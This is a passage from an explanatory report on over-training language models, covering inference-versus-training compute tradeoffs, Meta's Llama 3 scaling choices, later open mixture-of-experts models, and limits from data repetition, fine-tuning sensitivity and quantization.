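Sardana and colleagues tested this range by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, and so did the average error on a broad set of tests. But they trained only the smallest model on 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on up to 500 tokens per parameter and the 6-billion-parameter model on only 20.

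Sardana and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence for de Vries's critical size. But a loss that keeps falling does not rule one out. In the Chinchilla formula, a small model's loss also keeps falling however long it trains, towards a limit set by its size, and a larger model may already be below that limit. A better test would be to check whether a model well under 30% of the optimal size can match the optimal one.

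The experiments also showed that long training helps less than the usual fits predict. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of further data. A model a quarter of the optimal size would need only about 27% more training compute to match the optimal one under that fit, but about 81% more under a fit to all 47 runs. Even that second fit did not describe the smallest model's longest runs well.

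Both figures are much lower than de Vries's 188% and the 350% or so in the worked example. The estimates for a half-size model are closer together: 13% from all 47 runs, 20% from de Vries and 26% in the example. Halving a model's size is therefore fairly safe, but the extra compute needed to train a quarter-size model is very uncertain.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) examines whether labs can predict the results of over-training from small experiments. The team trained 104 models on three datasets, with up to 6.9 billion parameters and from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Over-training raised the loss for a given amount of compute, but at each ratio of 20 or more tokens per parameter, the same proportional increase in compute cut the reducible part of the loss by about the same percentage.

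Researchers predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, using only experiments on small models. Those experiments took 300 times less compute than the full run.

A lab can use loss predictions with a 0.7% error to spot a failed run, but not to choose between similar model sizes. In the worked example, that error would be 0.014, almost three times the loss penalty for training a half-size model instead of the optimal one on the same budget.

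### Other ways to trade training for inference

Over-training is one of several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson compared these techniques in 2023, and Epoch AI reproduces their estimates. The table converts the estimates from powers of ten into multiples. Each row gives the largest range over which a technique can make this trade at constant performance.

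| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Over-training | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning (removing parameters from a trained model) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search (looking ahead through possible moves in a game) | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

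The first row means that a lab can cut inference compute to a fifth by using up to 16 times as much training compute. This is close to the worked example, where a model a fifth of the size needs 14 times the training compute. Of the methods in the table, over-training has the narrowest range in inference compute and the worst trade-off between training and inference compute, at least when a lab takes it to its limit.

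Repeated sampling, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, usually makes the opposite tradeoff to over-training, because the lab spends less on training and more on inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar tradeoff for reasoning models on a test of difficult science questions. A model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute matched its score by using 14 times as many tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats the number of attempts as a variable to choose along with model size and the amount of training data.

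Epoch AI uses these exchanges to argue that labs should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can cut inference compute tenfold by training with ten times the compute. Doing so would bring each to 10 units and reduce the total from 101 to 20. More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^t divides inference compute by 10^i, total compute is lowest when training makes up i/(i + t) of it. That share is half when t and i are equal, and 37% for the over-training row, where t = 1.2 and i = 0.7.

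Whether to shrink a model further depends on how much extra training compute a lab would need for a given saving in inference compute, starting from its current model size. This trade-off gets less favourable as the model shrinks. In the worked example, training takes 56% of lifetime compute at the level of demand where the half-size model is best, but only 22% where the quarter-size model is best. Epoch AI recognises that inference could come to take most of the compute if labs used up all the ways of saving on it.

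### Making a model faster without shrinking it

Under the 2N rule, all models of the same size take the same compute to run, but their speeds can differ a lot. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that models of the same size can differ by up to 3.5 times in latency, the time a user waits for an answer. Much of the difference comes from the number of layers. A chip can do the work within one layer in parallel but has to go through the layers in order. One 1-billion-parameter model, MiniCPM-1B, was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 times as many parameters.

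Bian and colleagues added the model's shape (its width divided by its number of layers) to the Chinchilla formula and fitted it to small models. They used it to design Morph-1B, a wide and shallow model that was 1.8 times as fast as similar open models and about as accurate. They measured latency on a single chip answering one request at a time, which is unlike a busy service. The paper's 2025 conference version also measured throughput, in tokens per second, and found that wide, shallow models did better with larger batches of requests too.

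In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They kept the number of layers fixed and varied the width and the division of parameters between attention and the rest of each layer. Compared with Meta's Llama 3.2 design at the same training budget, the models they chose for speed had up to 42% more throughput and were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate, while other models were up to 2.1 points more accurate. They did not test models of 7 billion parameters or more, and it is unclear whether the results apply to mixture-of-experts models.

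A design that raises throughput by 42% cuts the chip time per token by 30%. To get the same saving by shrinking the model in the worked example, a lab would need about 5% more training compute and 50% more data. The better design weakens the case for a smaller model because it leaves less chip time for inference to save.

### Demand and usefulness

All these calculations assume that the lab knows the demand for a model before training it. Sardana and colleagues state this assumption, and Epoch AI acknowledges that perfect foresight is unrealistic. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman call the approach impractical for this reason. They prefer to set limits on model size, training data and latency, since developers often choose a model size that fits the memory of a particular device.

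A rough forecast may be good enough, though, because the two mistakes are not equally expensive. If a lab trains the half-size model and nobody uses it, it has wasted 26% of the compute-optimal training budget. If it trains the full-size model and demand is enormous, its inference bill is twice what it could have been. A lab that is unsure about demand therefore has some reason to choose the smaller model.

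Sardana and colleagues also assume that demand does not depend on the model's size. They note that a smaller model of the same quality may attract more users because it responds faster, which would strengthen the case for it.

The most important assumption is that two models with the same loss are equally useful. This seems close to true on average. Sardana and colleagues found a tight relationship between loss and average test accuracy, and Gadre and colleagues could predict a model's average error on 17 tasks from its loss.

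Error on a single task is harder to predict than the average error across tasks. For one model with 6.9 billion parameters, Gadre and colleagues' prediction of the average error was off by 0.05%, but their prediction for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was off by 26%. With two other training datasets, the HellaSwag predictions were off by about 80%. Gadre and colleagues also left open how much of the benefit of over-training remains after post-training.

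Some evidence suggests that the errors favour large models on some tasks. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) compared the best model sizes for answering factual questions and for writing code. It found that factual knowledge was "capacity-hungry", meaning that it benefits from more parameters than the model size that minimises overall loss, while code was "data-hungry". An over-trained model may therefore match a larger one's loss and write code at least as well, but answer fewer factual questions correctly.

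## Why was Llama 3 over-trained, and have other open models followed?

Meta's Llama models are the best-known example of over-training. They are open-weight (or "open") models, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them, and Meta has published papers on how it trained them.

### The first LLaMA models

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) introduced the series with four models in *LLaMA*. They objected that Hoffmann and colleagues' method finds the best model for a training budget but ignores the cost of inference. They argued that a developer with many users should choose, among equally good models, the one that is "not the fastest to train but the fastest at inference". They reported that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but that their own 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

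| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |

The largest LLaMA model had almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, and smaller models had higher ratios. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests with a thirteenth of the parameters. It took about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, because GPT-3 was much larger than it should have been. Over-training was still fairly mild. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, the smallest LLaMA model used about 1.4 times the compute of a compute-optimal model with the same loss.

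### The Llama 3 family

In April 2024, Meta (2024) released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 and 210 tokens per parameter respectively. Meta put the compute-optimal amount for an 8B model at about 200 billion tokens, so it trained its 8B model on around 75 times that amount. In July, Meta released a 405B flagship trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter.

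According to Meta's announcement, the 8B and 70B models kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, which means that each doubling of the data gave roughly the same gain. In the Chinchilla formula, each doubling reduces the loss by about 22% less than the one before. If Meta's description is accurate, the formula underestimates the value of very long training. Sardana and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where fits to shorter runs overestimated that value. Meta described the trend in one sentence, without loss figures, so it is hard to give that description much weight against the 47 runs that Sardana and colleagues published.

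Meta used extra training compute in two different ways in the Llama 3 family. Llama 2's largest model also had 70 billion parameters but trained on only 1.8 trillion tokens, so Llama 3 70B used about eight times the compute at the same size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives this as an example of how labs can scale up training without scaling up models. The Llama 3 flagship used almost 50 times the compute of Llama 2's largest model, with 5.8 times the parameters and 8.7 times the tokens.

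Even with long training, the smaller Llama 3 models scored below the 405B flagship. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, reports that after post-training the 8B, 70B and 405B models scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU, and 32.8%, 46.7% and 51.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The 70B model came within about four points of the flagship on both tests while using a sixth of the compute per token, which makes it attractive to serve.

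### Meta's own scaling study

Meta did not rely on the Chinchilla ratio to choose the flagship's size. It used Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget method on models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and fitted a power law to the best model at each budget:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta fitted a scaling law to its own data to estimate the best number of training tokens for a given compute budget. Extended to the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. The flagship looks over-trained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but it was close to optimal by Meta's own estimate. Meta deliberately over-trained only the smaller models.

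The flagship's compute budget was 3,800 times the largest in the study, and such a long extrapolation is very sensitive to the exponent. The published constants, which include an exponent of 0.53, give about 10.5 trillion tokens. Raising the exponent to about 0.538 increases that by more than half, to 16.55 trillion.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the curves of loss against training tokens became flatter around the minimum as the compute budget grew, and concludes that the exact size of the flagship should matter little. The Chinchilla formula also predicts this flattening, because less reducible loss is left at larger budgets, so a flatter curve does not mean that choosing the wrong size wastes a smaller share of compute. Under this formula, the loss penalty for a model half the optimal size falls by about three quarters from 10²² to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the share of compute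 it wastes stays at 16%.

Meta also used the study to forecast the flagship's test scores. It first related training compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers, then that probability to accuracy, adding the Llama 2 models to cover higher levels of performance. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. This supports Meta's prediction of how well a 405B model would do, but it does not test whether 405 billion parameters was the best size, which would have required training a second flagship of a different size.

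### What over-training cost

The corrected fit from Besiroglu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much compute Meta could have saved by training larger models to the same loss. For the 8B model:

1. With 8 billion parameters, the parameter term of the loss is 0.173. With 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.032. Together they make 0.205.
2. In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term makes up β/(α+β), or 51%, of this total. The two terms would therefore be 0.105 and 0.100.
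3. Those values correspond to 34 billion parameters and 0.65 trillion tokens.
4. Training that model would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 8B model took 7.2 × 10²³, or 5.5 times as much.

The table gives the same calculation for all three models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ideal model with equal loss | Compute for the ideal model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 34 billion parameters, 0.65 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
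| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 186 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 598 billion parameters, 9.9 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 |

Over-training the 8B and 70B models took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than training their compute-optimal counterparts would have. This is a large share of the two models' training compute but only about 8.5% of the flagship's, so Meta got better small models by giving up very little compute that could have gone to the flagship.

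Each of the two small models matches its ideal counterpart in total operations, for training and serving combined, after serving about 11 trillion tokens. Sam Altman once gave a figure of 100 billion words a day for OpenAI, or roughly 130 billion tokens, and at that rate it would take almost three months. The sizes Meta chose would minimize total operations only at much higher demand, about 65 trillion tokens for the 70B model and 190 trillion for the 8B. These thresholds would be lower if measured in dollars instead of operations.

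These estimates are rough, especially for the 8B model. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, and Llama 3 used 30 times as many. The 70B and 405B models are also far larger than the models used for the fit. The training text was different too, so the losses are not directly comparable.

Small errors in the predicted loss also change the ratio considerably. The 8B model is so close to the limit set by its size that an error of 0.01, or 0.5% of the loss, would change its ratio from 5.5 to about 4.2 or 7.2. With Hoffmann and colleagues' uncorrected constants, the ratios would be 2.5 for the 8B model and 1.1 for the 70B. Sardana and colleagues' fit to heavily over-trained models also suggests a lower ratio for the 8B, since under that fit a quarter-size model needs only about 81% extra compute.

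For the flagship, the corrected fit recommends about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which disagrees with Meta's law. The two agree better at the 8B model's budget, where the corrected fit recommends 81 billion parameters and Meta's law gives between about 60 and 95 billion, depending on how one treats the rounding. Disagreements between scaling laws are common. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to quite different conclusions, and that papers often leave out details needed to check them.

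Training the 8B model probably used at least twice the compute needed to reach its loss. The excess for the 70B model was much smaller and may have been close to zero.

### Why Meta trained small models for so long

The reason Meta gives most clearly for over-training Llama 3 is efficient inference. In its announcement, Meta acknowledges that larger models can match the 8B and 70B with less training compute, but says that people generally prefer smaller models because they are much more efficient to run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that the small models outperform compute-optimal models with the same inference budget. This is a weak claim on its own, because it compares models of the same size and ignores the extra training. By the corrected fit, an 8B model's loss falls from 2.14 after 200 billion tokens to 2.02 after 15 trillion.

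The design of the 8B model also suggests that running costs mattered. It has a billion more parameters than Llama 2 7B, but a new tokenizer splits text into up to 15% fewer tokens, so processing the same passage takes about the same compute. Meta also adopted a form of attention that needs less memory during inference, and reported that the 8B model was about as efficient to run as Llama 2 7B.

Erdil attributes over-training across the industry largely to the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. That demand may explain why Meta went so much further with Llama 3, but Touvron and colleagues had already made the inference argument in February 2023, the month before GPT-4's release. Meta is also unusual in giving its models away. It runs Llama 3 in its own assistant, Meta AI, but much of the saving from a smaller model goes to outside developers.

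Those developers often have limited hardware, which is another reason to keep a model small. Touvron and colleagues gave this reason explicitly, writing that LLaMA-13B could run on a single graphics chip and that they hoped this would let more people use and study language models. For Llama 3, this reason is mostly an inference from the model sizes. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) expected the 8B model to run comfortably on a range of consumer machines, but that was a user's expectation rather than Meta's stated aim.

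Still, the models' memory requirements make it plausible. At two bytes per parameter, the 8B model takes up 16 gigabytes. Its ideal 34-billion-parameter counterpart would need 68, which would barely fit on one of the 80-gigabyte data-centre chips that Meta used for training. The 70B model needs two such chips, and its counterpart would need five. A model that does not fit is of little use to someone with a single small chip, even if it was cheap to train.

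Small models are probably easier to train only in that they are easier to divide among chips. Over-training a small model takes more computation to reach the same loss, which means more chip-hours in which something can fail. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and another 72 from the chips' memory while training its flagship model. It cites stability as a reason to avoid the mixture-of-experts design and complicated reinforcement learning, but not as a reason to choose fewer parameters.

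Plentiful data is a better explanation, although it is also inferred. Meta had prepared about 15 trillion tokens for the flagship and needed only more compute to reuse them for the smaller models. All three models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, which is hard to explain if Meta chose the best amount for each size separately. The first LLaMA models were similar, with 1.0 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones.

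Developers can also use a large model to help train smaller ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that Meta used the flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training. This helps explain their quality, but not why Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens. The flagship was still training when Meta released the first 8B and 70B models in April, so the finished model could have improved only the July versions. Erdil thinks other labs have relied more heavily on distillation.

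Cheap inference is therefore the best-supported motive for over-training Llama 3. The supply of data best explains why Meta stopped at 15 trillion tokens for every model size.

### Open models since Llama 3

Later open models have trained on even more text than Llama 3, but most of the large ones are mixture-of-experts models, which complicates the comparison. The table below covers models from four developers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's two models, and *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the Kimi Team's trillion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cover Nvidia's family, but the token count for Nemotron 3 Nano comes from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The smallest entry is from *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models separate from Kimi K2.

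| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Compute, as 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 16 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 360 | 36 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
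| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 110 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 2,100 | 210 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion | 7,800 | 790 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 1.1 billion | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 5,700 | 4,700 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 405B, for comparison | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

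The active counts for Nemotron 3 Nano and K2-Horizon 0.9B exclude embeddings, and the compute column covers pretraining only.

As with Llama 3, the number of training tokens depends much more on a model's family than on its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost four times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but was trained on only 3% more text. Nvidia trained its largest model on slightly less text than the two smaller ones. Developers seem to assemble one large body of text for each generation and train every size on most or all of it, so the smallest models have the highest ratios of tokens to parameters.

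Every model in the table was trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter. The small ones are clearly over-trained. Nemotron 3 Nano and K2-Horizon 0.9B have several times the ratio of Llama 3 8B, and *K2-Horizon* describes its 0.9B model as designed for devices with little memory and computing power.

The largest models are much less clearly over-trained. Sparse models do best with more tokens per active parameter than dense ones, and no published experiment has found the best ratio for a trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were trained on between 16 and 36 tokens per total parameter. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* found that reasoning accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, though in much smaller models. These families may therefore resemble Llama 3, with a flagship near the best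 size for its training compute and heavily over-trained smaller versions.

Comparing DeepSeek's two models also gives some idea of what a smaller model loses. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash scores lower than Pro on knowledge tests and attributes this to Flash's smaller size. Flash gets similar results on reasoning when it is allowed to think for longer, but it falls behind on the hardest multi-step tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that factual knowledge depends more on parameter count than other skills do.

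More surprisingly, every newer model in the table used less pretraining compute than Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about a quarter as much, despite having four times as many total parameters. Total parameters can therefore grow a great deal without more training compute, as long as few of them are active.

The need to limit inference compute clearly influenced the design of these models, but developers also reduced it in ways other than limiting size. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model's technical report, Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) instead of the 128 in DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the number would have reduced the loss by only 0.5–1.2% but raised inference compute by 83% for texts of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, but needs only 27% as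 much compute per token with a million tokens of text.

Nvidia went further in making speed less dependent on size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that its model, with 55 billion active parameters, has 4.8 times the throughput of Kimi-K2.6, which has 32 billion, and 1.6 times that of Qwen-3.5, which has 17 billion. The model replaces much of the usual attention with Mamba, a design whose compute grows more slowly with the length of the text. Nvidia ran its own model on different software from its competitors' models, so software may explain some of the difference. Even so, a lab that can make a large model this fast has less reason to train a small one.

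The newest large open model suggests that some developers now want more active parameters per token as well as more parameters in total. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, compared with 32 billion active in Kimi K2. According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, its developers argue that open models have been stuck at around a trillion parameters while post-training has advanced quickly, and that pretraining now has to catch up. To keep Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, Kimi K3 would need about 50 trillion training tokens, 50% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its pretraining would then take about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little less than Llama 3 405B.

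By the 2N rule, serving a token with Kimi K3 takes more than three times as much compute as with Kimi K2. The same article reports that Kimi had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it was short of compute.

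## How far can over-training be pushed?

Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model less than about a seventh of the compute-optimal size can never match the optimal one, however much text it trains on. A lab is likely to stop before that limit for other reasons. It may run short of text, and a heavily over-trained model may lose more of its ability when the lab fine-tunes or compresses it. The lab might also get better results by training a large model and making a small one from it.

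### Running short of text

The table uses the corrected fit to show how many tokens smaller models would need to match the compute-optimal model, both for Llama 3 405B's training compute and for ten times as much.

| Size relative to the optimum | Tokens needed, Llama 3 405B's compute | Tokens needed, ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10 trillion | 31 trillion |
| Half | 26 trillion | 79 trillion |
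| One third | 64 trillion | 200 trillion |
| One quarter | 180 trillion | 560 trillion |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. With that much text, a lab could train a model that performs as well as the first optimal model at half its size. At ten times the compute, the optimal model would need nearly all of that text even without over-training. Over-training therefore gets harder as training budgets grow, unless the supply of text grows too. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* estimates that web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

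Labs can stretch their text by training on it more than once. Each full pass is an epoch. The standard early study is by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. They estimated how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

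D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.

A lab with 33 trillion unique tokens would need about 6.4 epochs to train the quarter-size model in the first column of the table. The repetition would add about 16% to the training compute, which is small given that shrinking the model to a quarter of the optimal size already multiplies training compute by 4.5.

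The formula assumes that repetition never does any harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that it can. In about a quarter of their comparisons, several passes over a dataset left a model with a higher loss than a single pass. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and measured how many epochs it took before repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

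critical number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives four or five epochs at ratios up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, so over-trained models can repeat their text more often. According to Chai and Xiong, the harm from repetition depends on extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter, and an over-trained model has a lot of text for each parameter. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did best after about four.

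The quarter-size model that matches Chinchilla's budget has 1,300 tokens per parameter, and the formula would allow it about 15 epochs. But that ratio is more than four times the highest in the experiments, which also used very small models and left out weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that makes repetition less harmful. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that Qin and colleagues had inferred the opposite trend, with repeated tokens losing value as tokens per parameter rise. Chai and Xiong attribute this to the method, because tiny errors in a fitted formula become large errors in the estimated value of a token where the loss curve is nearly flat. The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text, as twelve epochs were better than one on web pages but worse on code.

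A shortage of text can also be a reason to train larger models. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. With the usual settings, their models got worse beyond a certain number of parameters or epochs. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, the loss kept falling as the models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters for every token. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the lowest loss this combination could achieve.

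They then trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them. If text is scarce and compute is plentiful, a lab may therefore get its best small model by first training a much larger system for it to imitate. The experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, so applying their results to frontier training is a very long extrapolation.

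### Harder fine-tuning

Labs nearly always fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They tested copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on example conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy was no better than one with half as much pretraining.

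They call this "catastrophic overtraining". In OLMo-1B it began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, somewhat above Llama 3 8B's 1,900. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but that model was trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Nemotron 3 Nano and K2-Horizon 0.9B were trained far beyond the ratio at which OLMo-1B got worse.

The proposed mechanism is "progressive sensitivity", meaning that a given change to a model's parameters does more damage the longer the model has trained. To test this, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters and added random noise to those parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had seen more text. Up to a point, the benefit of extra training outweighed the extra damage, but after that the noisy models got worse.

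They also proved that this happens in a simple linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which raises the loss by at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ² is the noise variance. The strong early features are worth learning, but once σ falls below 2dγ², each new feature increases the noisy network's loss.

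Later work has partly supported the finding. *EvoLM* (2025) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that the benefit of more pretraining levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. When the models were tested after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, very long pretraining gave little further benefit and sometimes seemed to do harm.

The main disagreement is about the cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) also found that copies of a model saved later in pretraining forget more when fine-tuned, but they attribute this to the learning rate rather than the number of tokens. Lowering the learning rate during pretraining lets the model settle into a "sharp" region, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss a lot. The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose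 developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness and forgetting stayed roughly level until the learning rate fell, then rose abruptly.

This weakens the OLMo-1B result, because the later copies of that model had lower learning rates as well as more training. The small controlled experiments are harder to explain this way, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and the longer runs were still more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so both accounts could be partly right. Rofin and colleagues say their evidence for the link between learning rate and sharpness is correlational.

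If sharpness is the problem, labs can reduce it by changing how they train models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, including Springer, 2026) tests a training method that favors flatter regions. At each step, the training software moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, then calculates the update from there. For a model with 60 million parameters and 3,200 tokens per parameter, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%.

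The method roughly doubles the compute for each step, but a lab needs it only at the end of pretraining. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method on another 50 billion. This reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% compared with ordinary training on the same text, and the added compute was about 1% of the whole run. Catastrophic overtraining therefore looks like something labs can reduce rather than a fixed limit on tokens per parameter, although most of this evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

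### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Labs often train models with 16-bit numbers and then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to store the parameters by three quarters. A lab that wants cheap inference would like to both over-train and quantize its model.

The two may not combine well. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that quantization raises the loss by about:

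δ = K × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

P is the number of bits after rounding, and K, a, b and c are positive constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage grows with tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as P falls. At a high enough ratio of tokens to parameters, more pretraining makes the quantized model worse even though the original model keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding errors do more harm.

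Here too, the learning rate may be the real cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in open models, the damage from quantization rises abruptly when the learning rate falls, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. It attributes most of the earlier result to the learning rates Kumar and colleagues used. The flatter training method also cut the damage from 4-bit quantization by 40% in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

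Labs can avoid much of the problem by using fewer bits during training. Kumar and colleagues treated the cost of training as proportional to the number of bits, so that 6ND becomes 6ND × P/16. Rounding during training also makes the model behave as if it had fewer parameters:

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/g))³

The constant g measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Balancing the two effects, they predicted that 7 or 8 bits would be best for a given budget. They thought that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. For models of a fixed size, the best number of bits would rise with tokens per parameter, so over-training would take more compute per token.

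Later results are more encouraging. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a heavily over-trained model with 12 billion parameters, trained in a 4-bit format on 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 830 per parameter. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training, and it was about as accurate on most tests. Kumar and colleagues had fitted their constants to small models and a different number format, and warned that the exact values might not carry over. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares 4-bit training methods on medium-sized models, leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for post-training.

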